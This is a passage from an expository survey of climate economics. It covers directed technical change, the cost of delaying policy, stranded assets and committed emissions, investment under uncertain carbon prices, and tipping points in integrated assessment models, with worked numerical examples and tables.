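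A tax on the dirty input also redirects research, because it shrinks the market for dirty machines. In this example, a tax of about 36% would have the same effect on research as the initial 152% subsidy, but it would make energy expensive before there was a good replacement. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore recommend both the subsidy to redirect research and a lower carbon tax to limit emissions until the new technology is ready. In one of their calculations, a government that relies on the tax alone has to set it 40 times higher at the start.

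Rising fuel prices can also push research towards clean technology without any policy, if dirty production depends on a resource that is running out. This might help with oil, but it helps much less with coal, which will remain plentiful for a long time.

### When clean energy is a poor substitute

Redirecting research is enough only if dirty production then stops growing. In the model, this requires ε to be at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is one third.

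If ε is between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy still moves all research to clean technology. But as clean technology improves, the economy gets richer and the dirty input becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises and people produce more of it. When ε is 1.25, dirty production keeps growing without limit, by about 0.3% a year. Avoiding disaster then requires permanent regulation, as Stern argued.

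If ε is below 1, researchers move to the less advanced clean sector even without a subsidy. But the economy still cannot grow unless both the clean and dirty inputs grow, so the only way to avoid disaster is to stop growth, which is the Greenpeace answer.

Acemoglu and colleagues thought high values of ε were realistic for energy, since a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm does the same work as one from a coal plant, but they assumed their values of 3 and 10 rather than estimating them. They also added the condition that people can store and transport renewable energy efficiently. This condition matters a great deal because solar power without storage is a poor substitute for coal after sunset. Cheaper batteries therefore lower the cost of clean energy and also raise ε, which makes it more likely that a temporary policy will be enough.

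The optimistic result also depends on what the clean research produces. In one variant in the paper, researchers can only make existing machines pollute less, as scrubbers do in Pindyck's example of coal-burning utilities. Subsidies still prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent and they slow growth, because cleaner exhaust never gives anyone a commercial reason to abandon the dirty machine.

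### What delay costs

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the loss from postponing the best policy, expressed as an equivalent permanent cut in consumption. They used Stern's and Nordhaus's rates of pure time preference, 0.1% and 1.5%.

| Delay | ε = 10, rate 0.1% | ε = 10, rate 1.5% | ε = 3, rate 0.1% | ε = 3, rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
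| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

Delay costs more when clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. In that case, the economy will abandon dirty technology almost completely once it switches, so progress in that technology during the delay will be of little use afterward.

The paper concludes that the discount rate has little effect on the best policy when substitutability is high. With ε at 10, all research should switch to clean technology immediately at either Stern's discount rate or Nordhaus's, but a ten-year delay costs about 12 times as much at Stern's. With ε at 3, the best time to switch also depends on the rate. At Stern's rate research should switch at once, but at Nordhaus's it should switch only after about 50 years, and temperatures then rise for some 300 years, to a maximum close to the 6°C that the paper defines as a disaster.

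The choice of policy can matter more than its timing. Relying on a carbon tax alone costs between 1.02% and 3.15% of consumption in the four cases. At Nordhaus's discount rate, relying on the tax alone is worse than waiting 30 years and then using both the tax and a research subsidy.

Switching to clean research also slows growth temporarily, because researchers stop improving the machines that produce most of the output. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty and ε is 3, output takes three years to reach the level it would have reached in one year without the switch. If ε is 10, it takes 19 years, or 28 if the switch is delayed by ten years.

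All of these figures assume that the environment repairs itself at a steady rate unless it reaches the point of no return. In the run with ε at 10, the temperature returns to its pre-industrial level after about 90 years. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that carbon dioxide really declines more slowly, which would require a longer-lasting tax. Their model therefore understates the lasting harm from moderate warming, and probably the cost of delay as well.

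### Sunk money that leaves knowledge behind

The 2012 model has no uncertainty and no learning about the climate, so it has no option value. Acemoglu and colleagues left environmental risk to future research. Pindyck's policy cost the same whenever society adopted it, but in this model the cost depends on what people did beforehand, and early spending also makes later action cheaper.

In the two-period example from the beginning, the danger was 20% likely, waiting would cause damage of 50 if the danger was real, and acting cost 20. Waiting was better because it cost only 14 on average. Suppose that delay also raises the later cost of acting from 20 to 30, because dirty technology has moved further ahead. Waiting then costs 0.2 × (50 + 30) = 16 on average, still less than 20. The later cost of acting would have to rise above 50 before this effect alone justified acting now.

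What the spending produces matters more. A power plant may be worth little if the danger proves unreal, but knowledge of how to build cheap power plants keeps its value. The formula counts this lasting value as a recoverable share of the cost. With the later cost still at 20, acting now becomes the better choice if more than 37.5% of the spending is recoverable. With the later cost at 30, the threshold falls to 25%.

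This reasoning favours research that would be useful whether or not the danger is real. A research programme that costs 2 today and helps only if the danger is real must save more than 10 later in that case, because the chance of needing it is only one in five.

Early policy also has a lasting effect, though. The number of researchers in the model is fixed, so everyone who moves to clean technology stops improving dirty technology. Once clean technology is ahead, research stays there even if scientists later discover that warming is harmless. Society would then have given up years of progress in the technology it was already good at. That loss is smaller than a ruined climate, but like sunk capital, it counts against acting early.

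### Evidence from cars and shale gas

Research responds to energy prices. *Transition to Clean Technology* (2016) cites earlier work which found that makers of air conditioners turned from producing cheaper units to producing more efficient ones after the oil price rises. David Popp found in US patent data from 1970 to 1994 that higher energy prices and earlier inventions both led to more energy-saving inventions. But evidence from national totals is uncertain, because a recession or a boom can affect both energy prices and research.

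In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing individual companies in the car industry. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. Their data covered 80 countries over several decades, and they counted only valuable inventions, meaning those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

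Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of taxes, and carmakers sell in different places. General Motors depends more on American drivers and Toyota more on Japanese ones, so a change in one country's fuel tax affects them unequally. Aghion and colleagues used these differences to calculate a separate fuel price for each company. They related each company's clean patents to its fuel price in the previous year, its own earlier clean and dirty patents, and the patents of other companies in the countries where its inventors worked.

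Companies that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Those with a history of clean inventions went on to produce more of them, and the same was true of dirty inventions. Inventors also innovated more in whichever technology other firms around them were developing. These findings are the strongest evidence for the 2012 model because they show its main mechanisms in the behaviour of real companies.

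However, patents measure invention, which does not always reduce emissions. Aghion and colleagues treat improvements in the fuel efficiency of ordinary cars as a separate "grey" category. A more efficient petrol engine burns less fuel per kilometre but also makes petrol cars more attractive, so it could raise or lower total emissions.

The American shale gas boom tested the opposite case by making a fossil fuel cheaper. Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal, so switching to it reduces emissions at first. But cheap gas also shrinks the market for wind and solar power. In *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (2024), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues modelled coal, gas and clean energy together and fitted the model to the US electricity sector. They found that the boom discouraged clean innovation enough to raise long-run emissions significantly, and that under some conditions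 such a boom can prevent the transition to clean energy altogether.

In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues also documented that green electricity innovation collapsed during the boom. The timing fits their explanation but does not prove it, because other things that affect energy research changed in the same years. The long-run result comes from the model and depends on its assumptions. Still, the case suggests that a compromise policy that cuts emissions today can make deeper cuts more expensive later if it shifts research away from green technology.

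In *Green Innovation*, Hémous (2024) makes the broader claim that choices about the direction of technology largely explain why otherwise similar countries emit such different amounts of carbon dioxide per person.

### How much clean research borrows from dirty research

The 2012 model assumes that clean research builds only on clean research. It also assumes that progress never gets harder, so a mature technology is as easy to improve by 10% as a new one. Both assumptions make the leading technology's advantage last.

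Changing the second one has a large effect. Suppose a technology that is twice as advanced is also twice as hard to improve by a given percentage. In the example with ε at 3, clean research then earns 79% as much as dirty research instead of 40%, and the initial subsidy falls from 152% to 26%. Redirecting research is still justified, but much less urgent. The model also assumes that researchers don't get in each other's way when they all move to one sector. If they do, the best policy would probably move them more gradually.

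Donald (2023) examined the first assumption in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*. Inventors of clean technology have often borrowed from other fields. Tesla's engineers made their first prototype by replacing the combustion engine in a petrol car with batteries, and Bell Labs built the modern solar cell using existing semiconductor research on silicon. Such borrowing helps a less advanced technology catch up, which works against the market size effect.

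Donald measures the balance between the two with the spectral radius, which is roughly the factor by which a technological lead carries over from one period to the next. If it is above 1, leads grow by themselves and only a very large policy can redirect research. If it is below 1, leads fade and any lasting policy has some long-run effect. Donald used citations between US patents to trace who borrows from whom, and found values just below 1 for both transport and electricity.

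That would mean no permanent lock-in, but very slow change. Donald simulated a carbon price of $51 a ton and a 30% subsidy for clean innovation. In the long run, these policies more than doubled the prevalence of clean technology, but half of the adjustment took 121 years in transport and 127 in electricity. If the adjustment follows a steady exponential path, only about 15% of it happens in the first 30 years.

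This undermines the idea that a government can subsidise clean research for a few decades and then stop. If leads fade, a clean lead will also fade after the policy ends, though just as slowly. It also changes the roles of carbon prices and research subsidies. When the carbon price equals the full social cost of emissions, Donald's best policy gives clean technologies smaller research subsidies than they would get without spillovers, because other inventors borrow little from them. Clean subsidies should be larger when the carbon price is too low. With such subsidies, even a carbon price at a tenth of the right level loses little welfare. With no carbon price, the losses are far greater because the government has to shut down dirty research, and clean inventors lose the ideas they would have borrowed from it.

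Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that their qualitative results hold even if the sectors borrow some ideas from each other, as long as clean research can eventually continue without new ideas from dirty research. That condition seems plausible for solar cells and batteries, but it is about the distant future, while Donald estimated how strongly the sectors depend on each other now.

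Donald checked the model against the 2010s. Between 2010 and 2021, hybrid and electric vehicles rose from 2.4% to 9.8% of new light vehicles in the United States, and non-fossil sources rose from 30.1% to 39% of electricity. The model reproduces this progress, but without spillovers it predicts dirty technology would have become more entrenched. This is useful evidence against the strictest version of lock-in, but it covers one country and one decade, and American buyers also benefited from research and factories abroad.

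### Countries that don't take part

Most climate policy is national, so if one group of countries taxes carbon, some polluting industries may move elsewhere, which economists call leakage. In a model with directed research, leakage can encourage dirty inventions as well as shift emissions, because larger dirty industries abroad are a larger market for those inventions.

Research can spread the benefits of policy in the same way. A factory in a country with no carbon tax will still buy solar panels if they are the cheapest source of power. In the 2009 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues extended their model to two regions and found that regulation in the rich North alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are sufficiently substitutable. The best policy still involved both regions. Leakage is therefore a stronger objection to a carbon tax in a few countries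 than to clean research subsidies there, because countries with neither policy can still adopt the technology that the subsidies make cheaper.

### Why solar power became cheap

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries both became roughly 90% cheaper during the 2010s. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used such trends to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels. They forecast the costs of energy technologies with a statistical method validated on data for more than 50 technologies, and estimated the probabilities of different cost paths instead of predicting a single one. They then compared three scenarios for the world's energy system. A fast transition was likely to save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting the savings from avoided climate damage.

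If this forecast is right, it nearly removes the sunk-cost argument for delay. In the two-period rule, spending that pays for itself even if the danger turns out not to be real is fully recoverable, so society should act however unlikely the danger is. But the forecast assumes that future costs will behave much as past ones did, and the owners of mines and power stations could be left with stranded capital even if the world as a whole saves money.

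It is harder to say how much of the fall in costs came from climate policy. Governments subsidised solar power for decades while it was expensive. Those subsidies caused the price fall if panels got cheaper because factories made more of them, but much of it would have happened anyway if the cause was general progress in materials and manufacturing.

Cost data alone can't easily separate the two explanations. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, and total production grows by 30% a year. Costs then fall by about 8% a year, so the assumption that they fall by 8% a year regardless of production fits the data equally well. The two explanations predict different costs only when that growth rate changes, but they have opposite implications for policy. A country that buys panels early makes them cheaper for everyone if production drives costs down, but just pays more than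 it would have by waiting if costs fall regardless.

The history of the solar cell supports both. Semiconductor research unrelated to the climate made the modern cell possible, as Donald's example shows, but that leaves open who paid for the decades of improvement that followed. The car patents are better evidence on this question than panel prices, because they record how companies facing different fuel prices changed what they invented. They make it unlikely that clean technology would have improved just as fast without policy, but because they concern cars, they can't show how much of the fall in solar prices the subsidies caused.

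## From 2010: Stranded assets and emissions locked in by existing capital

When economists in the 1990s weighed sunk capital against lasting climate damage, they mostly had clean equipment in mind, such as a wind farm that society might later regret building. But the money spent on a coal plant is sunk too, which is why the plant often keeps running when nobody would build it again. Models with inertia had partly captured this with a single number for how slowly the energy system changes. From 2010, researchers began to count the actual plants, and found that sunk investment in polluting equipment was a third irreversibility, in addition to the persistence of carbon in the atmosphere and the sunk cost of abatement.

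### Emissions already committed

Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it as usual until it wears out. Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews introduced the measure in 2010 and estimated the total for the world's fossil-fuel infrastructure at roughly 500 billion tonnes. Tong, Zhang and colleagues made a new count of the equipment in use at the end of 2018 (*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, 2019).

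They listed equipment by type, age and country, and assumed it would last as long and run as much as similar equipment had in the past. They gave a power plant 40 years and a car 15. A ten-year-old plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year therefore has 30 years left and commits the world to another 120 million tonnes. The table compares their totals with the carbon budgets, the amounts people could still emit with a 50 to 66% chance of staying below each temperature limit.

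| | Billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|
| Existing power plants and other electricity infrastructure | 358 |
| Existing industry | 162 |
| Existing transport, buildings and other | 138 |
| **All existing equipment** | **658** |
| Proposed power plants | 188 |
| Budget for 1.5°C | 420–580 |
| Budget for 2°C | 1,170–1,500 |

So the expected emissions from existing equipment alone exceeded the 1.5°C budget. That total assumes equipment will be used and retired as it was in the past, but owners can change those habits. The total ranges from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes under other assumptions about lifetimes and use, and closing power plants and factories five years earlier would cut it by 70 to 100 billion tonnes. To stay within the 1.5°C budget, owners would have had to retire these plants and factories before they were 25 years old or run them at less than 30% of capacity.

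China accounted for 41% of the total, largely because its plants were young. Its coal plants were 11 years old on average, compared with almost 40 in the United States.

The budget has since shrunk much further. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that 150 billion tonnes remain for 1.5°C, less than four years of current emissions. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions in the eight years since 2018 total about 300 billion tonnes. Even if the equipment that existed in 2018 had produced all of them, it would still have some 350 billion tonnes left to emit under Tong and colleagues' assumptions. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

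### What loses its value

If owners can't run their equipment as usual, some of it becomes a stranded asset, which means it loses its value before the end of its expected life. Fossil fuel reserves can be stranded too, and much of the early discussion was about them. In *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming*, McGlade and Ekins (2015) started from a budget of about 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050, which gave at least an even chance of staying below 2°C. Burning all known reserves would release about three times as much. Using a model that included the location and type of the world's fossil fuels, they found that a third of the oil, half of the gas and over 80% of the coal would have to stay in the ground until at least 2050.

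Capturing carbon from power plants made little difference to these shares. Carbon Brief's *Meeting two degree climate target means 80 per cent of world's coal* quotes the reasons: the technology was expensive, would start late, and could expand only at a limited rate.

Unburnable coal reserves cost their owners future profits, but little money has been spent on them apart from exploration and mines. A power plant, by contrast, is almost entirely a sunk cost. Tong and colleagues valued the world's emitting equipment at about $22 trillion. Power plants and industry accounted for only about $5 trillion of that but more than three-quarters of committed emissions. This is roughly $10 of equipment for each tonne of future carbon dioxide, against about $230 in transport. Early closure therefore looks most promising in power and industry, although the $10 leaves out the cost of replacing what closes.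 China accounts for nearly half of the two sectors' committed emissions, so much of the loss would fall in a country that was still paying for its industrialisation.

### A coal plant with a 40-year life

Suppose a country needs more electricity and can build either a coal plant for $1 billion or a clean plant with the same output for $1.6 billion. Both last 40 years and cost the same to run, but the coal plant emits 4 million tonnes a year. At a 5% discount rate, the building costs are equivalent to yearly payments of $58 million for coal and $93 million for clean power.

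Before either plant is built, choosing the clean one costs an extra $35 million a year, or about $9 for each tonne avoided. Once the coal plant exists, its $58 million a year is sunk, so replacing it costs the full $93 million a year, or about $23 a tonne. A carbon price of $15 a tonne would therefore make the coal plant a bad investment, but would not be enough to close it once it is built.

| Plan for the next 40 years | Building cost in today's money | Emissions |
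|---|---|---|
| Clean plant from the start | $1.60 billion | 0 |
| Coal for ten years, then clean | $1.88 billion | 40 million tonnes |
| Coal throughout | $1.00 billion | 160 million tonnes |

Building the coal plant and closing it after ten years costs more and emits more than never building it. Clean plants would have to become 32% cheaper during those ten years for the two plans to cost the same. Prices can fall that much, as they have for solar panels, but the country would still have emitted the 40 million tonnes.

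The coal plant is more attractive if the country will learn in year ten whether the danger is real, because it can then close the plant only if the danger is real. If we ignore the harm from the first ten years, coal is the cheaper first step unless the danger is at least 68% likely. If we count that harm at $50 a tonne when the danger is real, the threshold falls to about 25%. The option to close early therefore has some value, but the country may have to scrap the plant.

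When a country's demand for electricity is growing, a short delay can add more than the emissions from that period, which are all that Pindyck's account of waiting includes. The country builds a new plant while it waits, so a ten-year delay can commit it to 160 million tonnes of emissions instead of 40 million. Pindyck's account fits better if the country can extend the life of an old plant or save electricity for a few years, since neither requires a new 40-year investment.

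### Why an expensive sector may come first

In *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017) showed why making the cheapest emission cuts first can be a mistake when the cuts depend on long-lived equipment.

In their model, society has a fixed carbon budget and several sectors to clean up. It can't choose its emissions directly. It chooses how much clean equipment to install each year, and the installed stock determines how much it emits. Installing faster costs more per unit, because skilled workers and production lines are scarce. If c′ is the cost of the last unit installed in a year, r the discount rate and δ the rate at which clean equipment wears out, the best plan satisfies

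**(r + δ)c′ − yearly change in c′ = carbon price**

The left side is the cost of holding one more unit of clean equipment for a year, which is interest plus wear, minus any rise in the equipment's price. If that price will rise as installation speeds up, equipment bought today will be worth more next year, so it can make sense for society to pay more than today's carbon price alone would justify.

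Suppose a country has 30 years to clean up 60 factories and 30 housing estates, and each project avoids the same emissions. In each sector, the first project in a year costs $10 million, the second $20 million and the third $30 million. At an even pace, the country cleans up two factories and one estate a year, so it pays $20 million for the second factory and $10 million for the estate. If it refused to pay more than $10 million for any project, it would clean up only one factory a year and still have 30 left at the deadline.

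If the country followed that rule for 15 years and then caught up, it would have to clean up three factories a year. Cleaning up all the factories would cost $1.05 billion instead of $900 million. Discounting at 3% roughly erases the difference, but the factories would also have emitted more in the meantime, and under a fixed carbon budget some other sector would have to cut its emissions further.

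Vogt-Schilb and colleagues' simulation used cost data from the IPCC. In one comparison, it was better to pay $25 a tonne in industry than $15 in buildings, because industry had more emissions to cut and each cut needed more expensive equipment. They also compared their model with one in which society can choose any amount of abatement each year, whatever it did before, as in DICE. The best policy in that model was to spend $100 billion in the first year and cut emissions by 12 billion tonnes, about 40% of the world total, which is hardly possible in a year. In their model, it was to spend $300 billion to cut less than 1 billion tonnes. The carbon price was largely the same in both models. A low carbon price today is therefore weak evidence that society should spend little today, and first-year emission cuts are a poor measure of whether it is doing enough.

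This reason for acting early doesn't depend on technology getting cheaper with use, but it assumes that society knows its carbon budget. If the budget turns out to be looser than expected, society would most regret buying the expensive, long-lived equipment that the model favours. The model leaves out the option value of waiting to buy it.

### Investors who see the policy coming

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2018) asked how sunk capital changes the best climate policy. They added power plants to a version of DICE. Owners could leave dirty plants idle but could not convert them to other uses. Clean plants could not be converted either, but they became cheaper as the world built more of them. Investors in the model knew future policy and believed it.

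Such investors stop building dirty plants while the existing ones are still very profitable. In the example above, an investor who expects to close the coal plant after ten years needs it to earn about $130 million a year above its running costs, instead of $58 million, to recover the $1 billion. It might earn that much if other investors have also stopped building and electricity has become scarce, but only for a while. Baldwin and colleagues cite a parallel that they credit to the economist Roger Fouquet. When railways arrived, British coach companies stopped buying horses and equipment, and coach fares rose.

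With a strict 2°C limit, the best date to stop investing in dirty plants was 2020, or 2027 if owners could convert the plants into other capital. The world would keep using its existing plants fully until about 2045 and then leave some of them idle. With the milder damages in standard DICE, whether the plants could be converted made almost no difference this century, because policy was too weak to strand them.

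Sunk dirty capital is therefore a reason to act earlier, at least if strict policy is coming. It also works against the "green paradox", in which owners of coal and oil reserves who expect higher carbon taxes sell more fuel before the taxes arrive. Owners of power plants who expect the same taxes build less.

In this model the best carbon tax still equals the social cost of carbon, whether capital is sunk or not. The best policy adds a subsidy for clean plants, because private investors ignore the savings that their experience brings to others. The subsidy to the yearly return on clean equipment is

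**λ × (growth rate of clean capacity + rate of wear)**

where λ measures how strongly costs fall with experience. If λ is 0.3 and equipment wears out at 4% a year, the subsidy is 7.2 percentage points when capacity grows by 20% a year and 10.2 points when it grows by 30%. An early end to dirty investment means that clean capacity has to grow faster, so sunk dirty capital raises the subsidy at first.

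Governments often can't pass both measures. The table gives the welfare lost by using only one, as a percentage of consumption in the first year.

| Climate target | Can owners convert dirty plants? | Carbon tax only | Clean subsidy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Yes | 1.90% | 1.59% |
| Strict | Yes | 2.52% | 5.59% |
| Strict | No | 2.49% | 3.56% |

The subsidy alone is slightly better for a mild target and clearly worse for a strict one. Sunk capital narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. A government that can use only the tax should set it higher than one that can use the subsidy as well.

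### When investors doubt the policy

The weak point is the assumption that investors believe the government will keep the policy. Owners who expect it to back down will keep building, and those who already have plants have a strong motive to make it back down. In the example, the owner of the ten-year-old coal plant still has about $900 million of its cost to recover, and would gain from spending a good part of that on lobbying for a delay or compensation. Tong and colleagues note that the power sector and heavy industry often strongly influence policy. A country that spends ten years building coal plants may therefore find strict policy harder to pass as well as more expensive. This conclusion is inferred from owners' incentives, so it is less certain than the count of plants.

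Uncertainty about the carbon price also keeps existing plants open. *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (Rhoden, 2026) models 850 plants in 32 countries whose owners decide every five years whether to close them permanently. The carbon price moves between a low, a middle and a high level, and its average stays the same however far apart the levels are. The table gives the carbon price, in euros per tonne, at which a typical owner closes the plant.

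| Fuel | Price known | Price 50% higher or lower than average |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 40.5 | 44.9 |
| Hard coal | 41.9 | 46.9 |
| Lignite | 61.5 | 68.2 |

A volatile carbon price has to be about 11% higher than a stable one before owners close their plants, because they can't reopen them if the price falls. Gas plants close before lignite plants because their fuel is far more expensive, even though they emit about a third as much per unit of electricity.

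The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. At the central price of €80, every plant in the model closes immediately, which real owners have not done. The model leaves out payments for keeping capacity available, electricity prices don't rise as plants close, and owners can't shut a plant temporarily. In an earlier study that Rhoden cites, the owner of a coal station with ten years left closed it permanently at about €46 a tonne if temporary closure was impossible, but only above €162 if it was possible.

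The same doubt discourages clean investment. *Climate Investment Irreversibility* (Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied business contracts from around the world. It classed joint ventures, research collaborations and equity stakes as less reversible, and supply and licensing contracts as more reversible. In countries outside the European Union's emissions trading system, carbon pricing alone was associated mainly with more reversible climate investment. Irreversible investment rose where carbon pricing coincided with political stability, especially for expensive technologies such as offshore wind and geothermal power.

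American companies made more irreversible climate investments under President Biden than under President Trump. The increase was smaller for projects that the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's main climate law, was meant to support, which Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute to greater uncertainty about the law's future. These are correlations, and stable countries differ from unstable ones in many other ways. Contract type is also only a rough guide to how much money a company would lose by pulling out. Still, companies' emissions relative to their size fell more after irreversible investments than after reversible ones. A policy that companies expect a later government to repeal may therefore mostly encourage investments that reduce emissions less.

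## From 2013: Tipping points, slow learning and what proved reversible

In the earlier climate models, warming mostly does gradual harm. From about 2013, economists added tipping points to integrated assessment models. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or the Amazon rainforest, shifts to a new state and does not recover when temperatures fall. Economists also added decision-makers who revise their policy as events unfold. Enough time has passed since the first models to compare some of their assumptions about learning and permanence with what happened.

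### A threshold in an unknown place

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models policymakers who don't know where the threshold is and learn about it by watching how the climate responds as it warms.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1°C and 5°C of warming. Going from 1°C to 1.5°C then has a 12.5% chance of crossing it. If that doesn't cross it, the next half degree has a 14% chance, and the one after that 17%. Each safe step rules out the lower thresholds but makes the next step more likely to cross the threshold. This is dependent learning in Fisher and Hanemann's sense, except that every trial risks causing the damage.

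Lemoine and Traeger found that the possibility of a tipping point raises the best carbon tax, by more as time passes, and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. They later modelled several interacting tipping points in *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016). In that model, the tipping points nearly doubled today's best tax, lowered peak warming by about 1°C, and raised the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

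These results depend on the assumed effects of tipping. In the 2014 model, tipping immediately makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide or weakens the natural processes that absorb it. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points*, considered such an immediate effect scientifically questionable and had the damage build up over decades instead.

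### Insurance against a slow disaster

Lontzek and colleagues added a hazard rate for tipping to DICE. Each degree of warming above the 2000 level raises the yearly chance of tipping by 0.25 percentage points, a figure they derived from a survey of experts. This risk continues after warming stops, unlike the risk from a fixed threshold. If the temperature stayed 2°C above the 2000 level, the chance of tipping within a century would be about 39%.

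In their main case, tipping eventually lowers world output by 10%, over about 50 years. The chance that tipping has begun is 13.5% by 2100 and 48% by 2200. This risk raises the best carbon tax for 2005 by about half, from $10 to $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and a faster and more damaging event could more than triple the tax. The higher tax delays the expected date of tipping from 2214 to 2234.

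*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017) separated the effect of tipping from the effects of uncertain economic growth and of people's preferences. This working paper became *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai and Lontzek, 2019). The table converts the working paper's results to dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Assumptions | Social cost of carbon in 2005 |
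|---|---|
| No risk, preferences close to Nordhaus's | $10 |
| No risk, people more willing to shift consumption over time | $26 |
| The same preferences, with uncertain growth | $17 |
| The same preferences, with possible tipping | $51 |
| The same preferences, with both | $34 |

The change in preferences raises the social cost of carbon from $10 to $26. Without risk, that change is equivalent to lowering η in the Ramsey rule from 2 to about 0.67, below even Stern's value. Adding tipping raises the social cost from $26 to $51, although the expected damage is only 5% of output and there is a 75% chance that tipping will not start before 2150. Under other assumptions about tipping and preferences, without growth risk, the social cost ranges from $16 to $136.

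Tipping matters so much partly because its damage depends little on the ordinary ups and downs of the economy. The model's implied discount rate for climate damage falls from 3.7% to 2.4% when tipping is possible. Cutting emissions then works like insurance, which people buy even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back.

Once a single tipping process has started in this model, nobody can stop or delay its damage, so cutting emissions no longer has value as insurance against it. With several tipping points, as in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, crossing one can instead make others so much more likely that the social cost of carbon jumps. Five interacting tipping points and different preferences together raised the initial social cost from $15 to $116.

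### A carbon price that starts high and falls

Most models recommend a carbon price that starts low and rises. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, found nearly the reverse by treating carbon dioxide as a financial asset with a negative expected return. In their model, society chooses how much to cut emissions at a few dates between 2015 and 2300 and learns more about the damage at each one. Its well-being is

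**U = [(1 − β)c^ρ + β(E[V^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)**

where c is consumption now, V is well-being from the next period on and β is the weight on the future. ρ measures how willing people are to shift consumption over time, and α how willing they are to accept uncertain outcomes. Standard climate models set the two equal, so η has to describe both attitudes. At realistic levels of risk aversion, people in those models are so unwilling to pay for richer descendants that the early carbon price falls close to zero. When Daniel and colleagues separated the two, higher risk aversion raised the price.

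Daniel and colleagues' price starts above $100 a tonne, may rise briefly, and then declines over the following centuries. It declines because insurance becomes less valuable as people learn how bad the damage is, and because technical progress makes cutting emissions cheaper. Bad news is also worse if it comes late, because society has less time to respond. The starting price depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. The main case sets a temperature parameter for tipping at 6°C, and they admit that treating this as a global tipping point is "at best unduly conservative" and at worst arbitrary.

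They also calculated the cost of delaying all emissions cuts. A five-year delay is as bad as losing 11% of consumption in each of those years, and a ten-year delay is as bad as losing 23%, or about $100 trillion in total. These figures probably overstate what an earlier start could have achieved. The model has none of the inertia that Ha-Duong and colleagues had built into DIAM, so its cost curve implies that a price of $100 would immediately cut emissions by about 62%.

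Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen, in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, replied that the price should rise. They argue that damage grows with the economy, and that gradual learning only slows the rise in the price. If people can capture and store carbon, the price eventually falls, but only after more than two centuries. Growth is a strong argument for a rising price, because at 2% a year, damage proportional to output is 2.7 times as large after 50 years. The price would therefore fall only if it included a large insurance premium that soon shrank, or if abatement improved rapidly. The dispute matters to investors, since a plant that lasts 40 years depends more on later prices than on today's, but it matters less for deciding whether to start cutting emissions, because a rising path can also start high.

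*Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer et al., 2024) continued the financial approach with a newer model, CAP6, which again treats climate policy as insurance.

### Investing before the news arrives

Factories and power plants cannot be replaced as quickly as a carbon price can change. In *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate*, Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2025) accounted for both uncertainty about the climate and the higher cost of installing clean equipment faster. Uncertainty made the policy more expensive and moved investment earlier. Investment changed most in sectors such as heavy industry and agriculture, where emissions are high and cuts are expensive. In the 2024 version, *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies*, they traced these effects to a small chance of extremely high carbon prices, which arises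 when society learns its remaining carbon budget late in the century.

A small example shows why learning a deadline late favours starting early. A country must clean up 60 factories, and the yearly cost rises with the square of the number it cleans up that year. The deadline is equally likely to be 20 or 40 years away. If the country knew it had 30 years, it would clean up two factories a year. The table shows the cheapest plan, without discounting, when the country learns the deadline later.

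| When the country learns the deadline | Factories a year before the news | Afterwards, if it has 20 years in all | Afterwards, if it has 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Year 15 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

If it expected never to find out, it would have to clean up three a year from the start. Expecting to find out early is therefore a reason to begin more slowly, as in DIAM, but that reason is weaker the later the answer will come.

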